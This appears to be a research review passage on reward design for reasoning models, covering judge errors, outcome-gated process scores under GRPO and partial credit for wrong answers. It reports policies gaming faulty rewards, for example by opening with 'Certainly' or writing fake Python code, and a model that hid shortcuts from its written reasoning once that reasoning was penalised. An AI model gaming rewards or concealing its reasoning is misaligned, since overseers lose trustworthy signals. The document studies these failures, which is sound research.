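Using several judges may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that one specialised judge made on a medical benchmark. Three language models repeated its wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent judges. Judges' errors also tend to be in the same direction. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors were acceptances of wrong solutions in 14 of 20 test conditions.

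In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed how differently the two kinds of error affect a policy. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately introduced various errors into the checker, which gave a reward of 1 or 0. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

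Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy began its responses with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict which outcome would follow. These experiments did not use a reward model, but a policy can exploit a reward model that has learned to favour length in a similar way.

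### Training on wrong answers alone

Yao and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on pairs of wrong answers. Its accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, even though this training included no right answers. Its remaining wrong answers became less wrong, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

The gains in accuracy and calibration did not correlate with label accuracy. With more accurate labels, answers were slightly less wrong overall, but biographies were the only task that clearly improved on all three measures. For three of the tasks, the researchers also trained on right-over-wrong pairs and on half-and-half mixtures. The table shows accuracy after training on answers from all three models. "True labels" come from the programs that measured wrongness, and "GPT-4o labels" cover only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps.

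| Training pairs | Three blanks | Common sense | Shortest path | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.5% | 66.9% | 14.2% | – |
| Wrong over wrong, true labels | 58.1% | 69.7% | 22.6% | 4.6 |
| Wrong over wrong, GPT-4o labels | 56.5% | 67.7% | 30.3% | 6.0 |
| Right over wrong | 78.7% | 71.1% | 26.8% | 13.4 |
| Half and half, true labels | 74.0% | 74.8% | 27.4% | 13.2 |
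| Half and half, GPT-4o labels | 71.1% | 65.5% | 30.8% | 10.3 |

When training used only wrong answers, GPT-4o's imperfect labels led to a larger average gain than the true labels. One possible reason is that the answers in GPT-4o's pairs differed more, while the true labels also covered pairs with small differences. Some of the gain may also have little to do with the labels, and training on the same pairs with random labels would show how much.

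In the mixtures, true labels did better than GPT-4o's. The test sets had only about 60 questions for two of the tasks and 40 for the third, so differences of two or three points mean little. These results show neither that bad labels are harmless nor that they do serious damage. They also come from policies trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so they apply to Li and colleagues' scheme only by analogy.

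### What hard prompts lose

The averages give some support to the third premise. Right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by 13.4 points, more than any other training data, and hybrid labelling keeps all of those pairs. Replacing half of them with perfectly labelled wrong-over-wrong pairs did not produce a larger gain.

The results on the shortest-path task are less encouraging. Llama 3 8B solved it only 14.2% of the time at first. When all the training answers were its own, right-over-wrong pairs raised its accuracy only to 15.3%, while wrong-over-wrong pairs with GPT-4o's labels raised it to 29.2%. This is probably because right-over-wrong pairs can come only from problems the model sometimes solves, and there were few of these. Adding answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o closed most of the difference, raising accuracy with right-over-wrong pairs to 26.8%.

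Li and colleagues lose less by leaving out pairs of wrong answers because their nine responses also included some from stronger models. Even so, a prompt with one correct response loses most of its pairs, and a prompt with none loses them all. These are the prompts where the policy has the most to learn. Reinforcement learning without a reward model has a similar difficulty when every sampled response is wrong.

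Leaving wrong answers unranked may also limit improvements in calibration. Training on a mixture of both kinds of pair reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy the most, by 0.107, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for right-over-wrong pairs alone. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model needs to be trained on differences among wrong answers to learn how unsure it should be. A developer who cares only about the final answer might accept the smaller improvement, but it might not be enough if users rely on the model's confidence.

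Leaving C and D unranked does not make the reward model neutral between them either, since it will still score them differently based on what it learned from other pairs. A label that is right 60% of the time for good reasons could improve those scores, while one based on length could make them worse.

### Where the scheme is not cautious

The scheme leaves C and D unranked but ranks B above C, giving that ranking the same full weight as A above D. B makes two errors that happen to cancel, while C makes one slip in its last sum. If the aim is to reward good reasoning, ranking B above C is at least as doubtful as ranking C and D in either order.

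Pairs like this may not be rare on hard problems. Mang and colleagues' annotators found faulty reasoning behind 41% of right answers on AIME, and Wei and colleagues judged 46% of their sample of wrong answers to be almost right. If both figures applied to the same responses and were independent, about 19% of right-over-wrong pairs would rank a right answer with faulty reasoning above a wrong answer that was almost right. This is only a rough indication, because the figures come from very different models and problems.

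The reward model also has to learn from the ranking of B over C without access to the reference answer. If it can work out that the total is $28.75, it can learn to reward a correct total. On a problem it can't solve, it can fit the label only through some other difference between the responses, such as their wording.

Franzone and colleagues used a different order for their legal questions, comparing responses first by their support and then by their correctness. A correct legal conclusion is of little use without support, whereas a customer paying for a haircut mostly needs the right total.

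The scheme also treats the reference answer as always correct. If a misprint gave the haircut total as $28.25, C would be the only response in the correct set and would be ranked above A, B and D. A, the one sound solution, would be unranked against D, the most confused. The labeller could not correct this, because it compares reasoning only within the correct set.

Defective reference answers can be common among problems that models seem unable to solve. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues rechecked 18 problems where they had attributed the failure to an inability to combine correct steps, and found that five had defective reference answers. This is partly a selection effect, since a wrong reference makes a solvable problem look unsolvable.

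Leaving the wrong set unranked is a safeguard when the reference answer is defective. If no response matches the reference, every response goes into the wrong set and the prompt produces no labels. The damage occurs when a response reaches the same wrong answer as the reference, perhaps because the model made the same mistake or memorised the answer from the dataset.

### In defence of answers first

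Checking a final answer against a reference is usually the most reliable judgement a labeller makes. The Google researchers' answer checker was 98.9% accurate on correct answers, while the best model in their proof-grading test chose the right class only 54.0% of the time. In *S2J* (2025), judges' accuracy at picking the better of two responses rose to about 95% when they had the true answer. Without it, they chose wrongly on 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they could solve themselves.

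Ranking by answer first also limits the harm from mistakes in judging the reasoning. If the labeller wrongly finds an error in A, it may put A below B, but it can't put A below C. A scheme that let reasoning outweigh the answer could rank B and C more fairly, but a false alarm could then push a sound solution below a wrong one. Given how often graders raise false alarms, ranking B over C may be a reasonable trade-off. B still ranks below A, so the reward model gets some evidence that B's errors matter.

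Leaving wrong answers unranked is harder to defend when the reference answer is flawed, but a flawed reference would mislead almost any scheme that uses it. A developer could look for flawed references by having several strong models solve each problem and rechecking the reference wherever the models agree on a different answer.

### Ranking only the widest gaps

A developer could compromise by ranking only some pairs of wrong answers. The labeller would score each wrong response against a worked solution and a points scheme, and would rank a pair only if the scores were far apart. C and D would probably qualify, since one has a single slip in its last step and the other misunderstands what 15% means. Two responses with different small slips would stay unranked.

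GPT-4o improved from 56.2% on direct comparisons to 70.9% on the widest tenth of score gaps, which supports this approach. However, the approach would produce few labels. If the largest gaps were spread evenly over the prompts, a prompt with nine wrong responses would gain about four pairs, up from none at present.

People can also be inconsistent when they compare responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Because their "slightly better" choices were inconsistent, the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models.

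Narrower pairs could also stay in the data as weaker preferences. The developers of Llama 2 tried requiring a larger score gap for "significantly better" than for "slightly better", and chose the sizes by hand. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the reward model learn these sizes from the labels, including the range of gaps in which two answers count as roughly equal. On new pairs, their reward models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. They designed the method for people's graded preferences, so it would need testing on wrong solutions.

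Ranking C above D does not necessarily stop the policy from improving on C. One of the faulty checkers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments gave full reward to any answer close to the right one, and the policy soon earned it on nearly every attempt and stopped improving. But hybrid labelling would still rank C below A and B, so the policy would earn more reward by correcting its last step.

However, a wide gap doesn't protect against a consistent preference, such as one for longer answers. Yao and colleagues also tried choosing the longer of two wrong answers, which was right in 48.8% of pairs when they kept the half with the largest differences in length, and in 47.4% when they kept the top tenth. A labeller that favours length will give its widest gaps to pairs like these. Before training on wide gaps, a developer would need people to check a sample of them and count how often the longer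 response wins when it shouldn't.

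## Process scores that count only when the answer is right

Developers can also skip the reward model and use the answer-first order directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy writes several responses to a problem, and a program or an AI judge grades them. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 do this with an outcome gate, a rule that counts the reasoning score only if the final answer is right.

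Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, use one of the simplest versions. An AI judge decides whether a response is right and gives its reasoning a score $p$ from 1 to 5. The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\, p/4) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer earns the full reward of 1.0 if its reasoning scores 4 or 5, and it still earns 0.7 if its reasoning gets the lowest possible score. If the judge gives A a 4 and B a 1, the four haircut responses earn 1.0, 0.7, 0 and 0.

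### Comparing each response with its group

Most of these projects train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table compares H²R's rule with a reward of 1 for any right answer.

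| Response | Reward, answer only | Advantage | Reward, H²R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +1.31 |
| B | 1 | +1.00 | 0.7 | +0.63 |
| C | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.97 |
| D | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.97 |

B's bad arithmetic reduces its advantage by about a third, but training still makes B more likely. That changes only when the policy gets better at the problem. In a group of eight where every other response earns either 1.0 or 0, B's advantage turns negative when at least five of the other seven earn 1.0. On hard problems, where right answers with faulty reasoning are most common, training will nearly always reinforce a response like B.

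C and D get the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by switching between them. When Li and colleagues omitted this pair, their reward model could still score C well above D or the reverse. The drawback of equal rewards is that a nearly correct solution gets no more reward than a muddled one.

The near miss does get some indirect credit. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) describes GRPO as giving every token in a response that response's advantage. A and C share the line "15% of 25 is 3.75", so that line gets an advantage of +1.31 in A and −0.97 in C. The net effect favors this correct first step, but only because A is in the group.

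Tu and colleagues used groups of two responses. With only two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their scores, so the better response always gets the same positive advantage and the worse one the same negative advantage. A therefore gets the same advantage when paired with B as when paired with D, and when C is paired with D, both get zero advantage. Hybrid labelling produces the same five ranked pairs and leaves the same pair unranked.

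It also means that the 0.6 in the formula shouldn't matter, because any base reward between 0 and 1 gives the same winners. Yet Tu and colleagues report 45.65% accuracy with a base of 0.6, 42.75% with 0.5 and 42.03% with 0.7. If they normalised the rewards in the standard way, those differences of about three points are noise between training runs, and differences of that size in their other results may be noise too.

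### Taking the gate away

H²R's test problems come from HiMath, a set of 151 exam-style problems, each with a definition of a new mathematical concept followed by three linked questions. The policy trained on 105 of them and was tested on the third question of the other 46. During training, it also received solutions to the first two questions as hints.

With human-written hints, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 21 of 46 problems (45.65%) with the gate and 18 (39.13%) without it. It solved 19 with a softer gate that gave wrong responses some reward. Three runs of the full method solved 20, 21 and 22 problems, but the same gated reward with model-written hints gave 15, 19 and 20, so a gap of three problems could easily be chance.

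The comparison is still interesting because it is close to an experiment that Li and colleagues never ran. Tu and colleagues describe the ungated reward as a linear combination. If it kept the same weights, a wrong response could score at most 0.3, because the judge had to score its process at 3 or below, and a right one would score at least 0.7. Right answers would therefore stay above wrong ones, and in groups of two the only change would be that two wrong responses no longer tied. The result favours leaving wrong answers tied, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

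Tu and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong responses had a process score of 3 or more, which they treat as credit for plausible but invalid reasoning. Because of the cap, all of these responses must have scored exactly 3 out of 5. C, whose only error is in its last sum, would deserve about that score, so the 34.2% may mix reward hacking with fair partial credit. With the gate, the figure is 0.0%, presumably because it counts scores after the gate has set them to zero, since gating the reward doesn't stop a judge from giving a wrong response a 3.

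Two other features of H²R limit what it can show about outcome gates. The third question usually asks for a proof, so there is no final answer for a program to check. Instead, OpenAI's o3-mini, which is given a reference solution, judges both whether the proof is valid and how good the reasoning is. Its verdicts on validity seem decent (the researchers agreed with 19 of 20 chosen at random), but a response like B, which reaches the right answer through wrong steps, hardly exists when the answer is itself a proof.

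The hints also seem to matter more than the reward rule. When the researchers kept the gated reward but used hints from unrelated problems, accuracy stayed within about one problem of ordinary GRPO without hints for all three models they tried. If the process score raised accuracy much by itself, it should have done so there too.

*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence. Its questions require a policy to follow a chain of eight links through about 128,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, most of it irrelevant. The process score is the share of the people, places and other entities on the correct chain that the response names, divided by the highest share in its group of responses. Computing this score requires no AI grader, though an AI judge still decides whether the final answer is right. A right answer earns 0.7 plus 0.3 times the process score, and a wrong one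 earns nothing.

In one of their examples, a response correctly answers "Moroccan-Swedish" after going through the wrong song, "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance". Counting the entities can reveal this error, which a reward for the answer alone can't detect.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged its scores over five benchmarks. Rewarding only the answer gave 53.7, barely above the 53.3 the model started from. Adding the process score for every response gave 57.1, a gain of 3.4 points over rewarding only the answer. Adding it only for right answers gave 59.0, a further gain of 1.9. That further gain came mainly from two benchmarks, which improved by about five points each. On a third, adding the process score for every response did slightly better.

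Lin and colleagues suspect that the ungated policy learned to list names from the documents without reasoning about them. Their training curves don't fit that explanation well, because a policy that listed names to raise its process score should have ended with a higher process score than the gated policy. The ungated policy's process score was lower, and its total reward was higher only because wrong responses also earned some reward. A simpler explanation is that credit for wrong answers diluted the reward for getting the answer right.

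With the gate, the policy's responses grew longer, presumably because a longer response can name more entities. Around step 120, many of them hit the limit of 32,000 tokens before giving a final answer. Those responses earned zero, and the policy went back to shorter ones for a while. The gate discouraged padding here, but only because there was a length limit.

### A learned score for reasoning about code

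The clearest case of a policy exploiting an ungated score comes from programming. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built something close to what Li and colleagues had suggested for code.

Fan and colleagues had a language model write reasoning for each programming problem. The same model then wrote an improved version and a version with a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a gap in the logic. This gave three preference pairs per problem: improved over original, original over flawed, and improved over flawed. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model scores only the reasoning, from 0 to 1, and the policy receives that score only if its program passes every test.

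Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way raised its average over four coding benchmarks from 50.4% to 58.5%, compared with 54.9% for a reward based on the tests and correct formatting. When Fan and colleagues also counted the process score for wrong answers, it rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance on new coding problems stagnated. When they counted it only for correct answers, the score rose slowly and performance improved with it. A version that multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed fell in between.

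Even without the gate, a correctly formatted program that passed its tests never earned less than one that failed. The problem probably comes from groups in which every program fails. Only the process score differs within those groups, so the policy is trained only to raise the score the reward model gives it. With the gate, the policy learns nothing from those groups.

This reward model picked the better reasoning in only 62.6% of 219 pairs that the researchers checked by hand, so it is a little surprising that it helped at all. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.7%. Either a weak reward model is enough when the tests provide most of the signal, or part of the gain comes from something other than better judgement of reasoning. The reward model also helped in mathematics, raising the average over three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. More than half of that gain came from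 solving 10 instead of 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024.

### When every answer is right

If all the responses in a group are right, a reward based only on the answer gives each an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from them. Fan and colleagues consider it a strength of their method that the process score still separates these responses. Hybrid labelling also ranks correct responses against each other when it compares A with B.

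GRPO makes that separation much cruder than it is in the reward. Suppose four answers are all right, and under H²R's rule three earn 1.0 and the fourth earns 0.9 because the judge gave its reasoning a 3 instead of a 4. The three get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. The advantages would have been the same if the fourth had been wrong and earned 0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A judge that varies between 3 and 4 will therefore penalize sound solutions at random on problems the policy already solves. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, so a small difference in reward produces only a small difference in advantage.

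A judge can also fail by giving everything the same score. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, split the work between two models. A planner writes the reasoning, and a second model, the executor, reads it and writes the final program or answer. Training changes only the planner. In place of a gate, they multiply the score for the reasoning by its uplift, the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, measured over three attempts each:

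$$r = 0.5 \times \text{success} + 0.5 \times \text{quality} \times \text{uplift}$$

This is a stricter test of the reasoning than a gate. If the executor can solve a problem unaided, even excellent reasoning earns no bonus. If the reasoning lowers the executor's success rate, a high score for quality makes the penalty larger, which is odd but discourages fluent reasoning that misleads.

They tried several versions on programming problems with Qwen2.5-7B:

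| Reward for the planner | Average on four coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Success only | 52.28% |
| Success plus quality, without uplift | 51.55% |
| Full method, with an AI judge for quality | 51.5% |
| Full method, with a trained reward model for quality | 54.89% |

The AI judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used detailed written criteria and gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. If quality is always 1, the reward depends only on the executor's success rates with and without the reasoning. The rate without the reasoning is the same for every response to a problem, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. That leaves only a reward for success with the reasoning, and the result was about the same as rewarding success alone.

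Their trained reward model did better because it gave different scores to different reasoning. It was trained on groups containing one good piece of reasoning and several with planted flaws. On new groups of mathematics problems, it ranked the good one above a flawed one 99% of the time. The flaws were of the same seven kinds it had trained on, so this result is only weak evidence of how well it would detect mistakes that a policy makes naturally. The reward model also needed the uplift, since adding its score directly gave a worse result than rewarding success alone.

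Some AI judges give lower scores. In H²R, o3-mini's average process scores ranged from 2.43 to 3.89 out of 5, depending on the model and the hints. A developer can test for this issue before training by scoring a few hundred responses and checking how often right answers to the same problem get different scores.

### Groups with no right answer

An outcome gate gives every response in an all-wrong group a reward of zero, so all the advantages are zero. *Don't Waste Mistakes* reports that with 16 responses per problem, nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training and about 35% still were at the end. The policy uses computing time on its hardest problems but learns nothing from them.

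Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, which first appeared under the name *Spectral Policy Optimization*, propose grading these groups. A judge with a reference solution finds the first error in each response. If $s$ is the share of steps before that error, the response earns

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s - \gamma)}}$$

The paper gives the two settings as 10 and 0.5 but doesn't make clear which is which. Only $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ makes sense, because $\gamma$ is a threshold on a share, which can't exceed 1. With these settings, a response that fails at once scores about 0.007, one that fails halfway scores 0.5, and one that goes wrong after 80% of its steps scores 0.95. C's first step is right and its second is wrong, so it scores 0.5, while D scores 0.007.

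They used these grades only in groups where every answer was wrong, and only for the first three of 12 passes through the training problems. Once a group contained a right answer, its wrong answers earned zero again.

The gains were modest, with average scores over nine mathematics benchmarks 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO across five models, depending on the model and the judge. Some individual scores fell. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, dropped from 28.3% to 24.6% on AIME 2025. The most encouraging result was on AIME 2024, where one policy trained with the grades solved 23 of the 30 problems when given 16 attempts at each, including all 19 that the ordinary GRPO policy solved. On AIME 2025, both policies solved 21.

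Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn against this kind of reward in *CoRPO*. GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average, so when every response in a group is wrong but their grades differ, some score above average and are reinforced. If six responses earn −2 and two earn −1, the average is −1.75, and the two higher-scoring responses each get a positive advantage of 0.75 (before dividing by the standard deviation). In one batch from early in training, 18% of all responses were wrong but still reinforced.

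Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

$$\text{baseline} = \max(r_{\text{correct}},\ \text{group average})$$

With that threshold at 0, the two responses above get −1 and the other six get −2. The grades then determine only how strongly training discourages each wrong response. Once the average rises above the threshold, training compares right answers with one another, as in ordinary GRPO.

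Here is how each approach would treat a group of two wrong answers, C and D, again before dividing by the standard deviation. The two clipped versions use a threshold of 1, the reward for a right answer.

| Reward and baseline | Push on C | Push on D |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gate, group average | 0 | 0 |
| Graded by first error, group average | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Outcome gate, clipped baseline | −1 | −1 |
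| Graded by first error, clipped baseline | −0.50 | −0.99 |

Garg and colleagues' results are more mixed than their warning. They trained models to judge pairs of solutions, not to solve problems. After training on code, their method scored lower than GRPO on new code problems (65.5% against 67.1%) but higher on mathematics (61.7% against 60.2%). After training on mathematics, it scored lower on mathematics (61.5% against 63.0%) and slightly higher on code (47.2% against 47.0%). They read this as better generalisation, which the results from training on code support but those from training on mathematics barely do. Raising the baseline also weakens the reinforcement of right answers, so some of the effect may come from more cautious training in general.

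### How both results can hold

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, partly because "less wrong" means something different in each. In mathematics, a near miss like C contains steps that also belong in a correct solution, so reinforcing C reinforces those steps. Garg and colleagues' models gave each of two solutions a confidence rating. A reward of −1 meant the model had rated the two equally or the wrong one slightly higher, while −2 usually meant it had rated the wrong one much higher. Reinforcing the milder failure teaches the model to hedge, which does not bring it closer to finding the right solution.

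Many of Chen and colleagues' wrong responses were not really mistaken either. Their stronger models averaged about 6,000 tokens per response, with a limit of 8,192, so some sound solutions were cut off before the final answer. These count as wrong under an outcome gate, but reinforcing them carries little danger. The researchers say grading helps most with these cut-off responses and with localised errors, and much less when a response goes wrong at the start.

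Even so, their own theory contains the harm that Garg and colleagues describe. They analyse a problem with two steps, where the policy gets the first right with probability $p$ and then the second with probability $q$. Leaving out a common factor, the speed at which it learns each step is:

| Reward | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | $p(1-p)q$ | $pq(1-q)$ |
| Near misses earn half | $p(1-p)$ | $p^2q(1-q)$ |

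If $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.1, partial credit makes the policy learn the first step ten times as fast but the second step only half as fast. The second step slows down because of groups that pair a near miss with a response that was wrong from the start. The near miss scores higher, so training reinforces its wrong second step along with its right first one. Chen and colleagues prove that partial credit is still better overall when both steps start with a 50% chance of being right, assuming the judge always locates the first error correctly.

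Partial credit is therefore worthwhile while the policy rarely reaches the last step with sound reasoning, and less so later. That fits their decision to stop grading after the third pass. The value of partial credit also depends on the judge, and the earlier evidence on ranking wrong answers suggests that a judge with a reference solution can make the coarse distinction between C and D but not much finer ones.

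The combination in the last row of the table of pushes would avoid reinforcing any wrong response while still pushing C down less than D. Neither paper tries it on mathematics. It also has a weakness, because pushing every response down doesn't indicate what the policy should write instead.

### What happens to the writing

All of these rewards change what the policy writes, and the writing can improve without the reasoning behind it improving. Google (October 2026) reports in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that one training run accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

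A model can avoid a penalty on mentioning shortcuts by leaving them out of its reasoning, without changing what it does. Grading for correctness is different, because leaving out 15% of 25 doesn't help a response if the judge requires the tip to be worked out. The policy has to write 3.75, and the easiest way to do that reliably is to calculate it. Google's result therefore probably applies very little to arithmetic slips like B's.

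It carries over much better to guesses. Suppose a policy finds an answer by trial or recalls it from its training data. If it writes that it did so, a judge may give the reasoning a 1, and the response earns 0.7 under H²R's rule. If it writes a tidy derivation around the same answer and the judge gives that a 4, the response earns 1.0. The gate doesn't prevent this, because the answer is right both times. Training of this kind would teach a model to leave out admissions like one found in the audit by Ren and colleagues, where a model wrote that it was betting on its answer.

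A judge that counts retracted mistakes as errors rewards the policy for hiding them, even if it makes just as many. Telling the judge to ignore errors that the response later retracts removes that incentive. Telling it to give more credit for an honest "I have not proved this" than for a bluff would reduce the incentive to hide guesses.

Rising process scores can't show whether a policy is reasoning better or has learned to exploit the judge. In H²R, the average score rose from 2.81 for the policy trained without hints to 3.89 for the one trained with human-written hints, and Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that their reward was not being hacked. But the policy was trained to satisfy the same judge that measured the improvement, so a hacked reward would have produced the same rise. On AIME problems, responses from a policy trained with model-written hints also averaged 1,089 tokens,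 against 598 for ordinary GRPO, and contained twice as many intermediate conclusions. In one case, the ordinary policy cited two rules "by standard circle properties" without deriving them and got 276°, while the other worked through the steps and got the correct 336°. That is a real improvement in at least one response, though it may be due to the hints.

Process scores don't always lead to longer writing. Fan and colleagues' policy used 23.4% fewer tokens than one trained on test results and formatting alone, and Han and colleagues' planner ended up writing about 30 fewer tokens than one trained on success alone. Han and colleagues' uplift score is also harder to raise with superficial additions, because the reasoning has to help another model reach the answer. A high score shows that the reasoning is useful, but not that the planner arrived at it honestly.

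A developer who wants both valid solutions and candid reasoning could let the policy reason first without being graded, then have it write up a solution for the judge to score. That limits the direct pressure on the reasoning, although habits learned in the write-up could still spread to it. It also gives up part of ReCode's purpose, which was to improve the reasoning itself.
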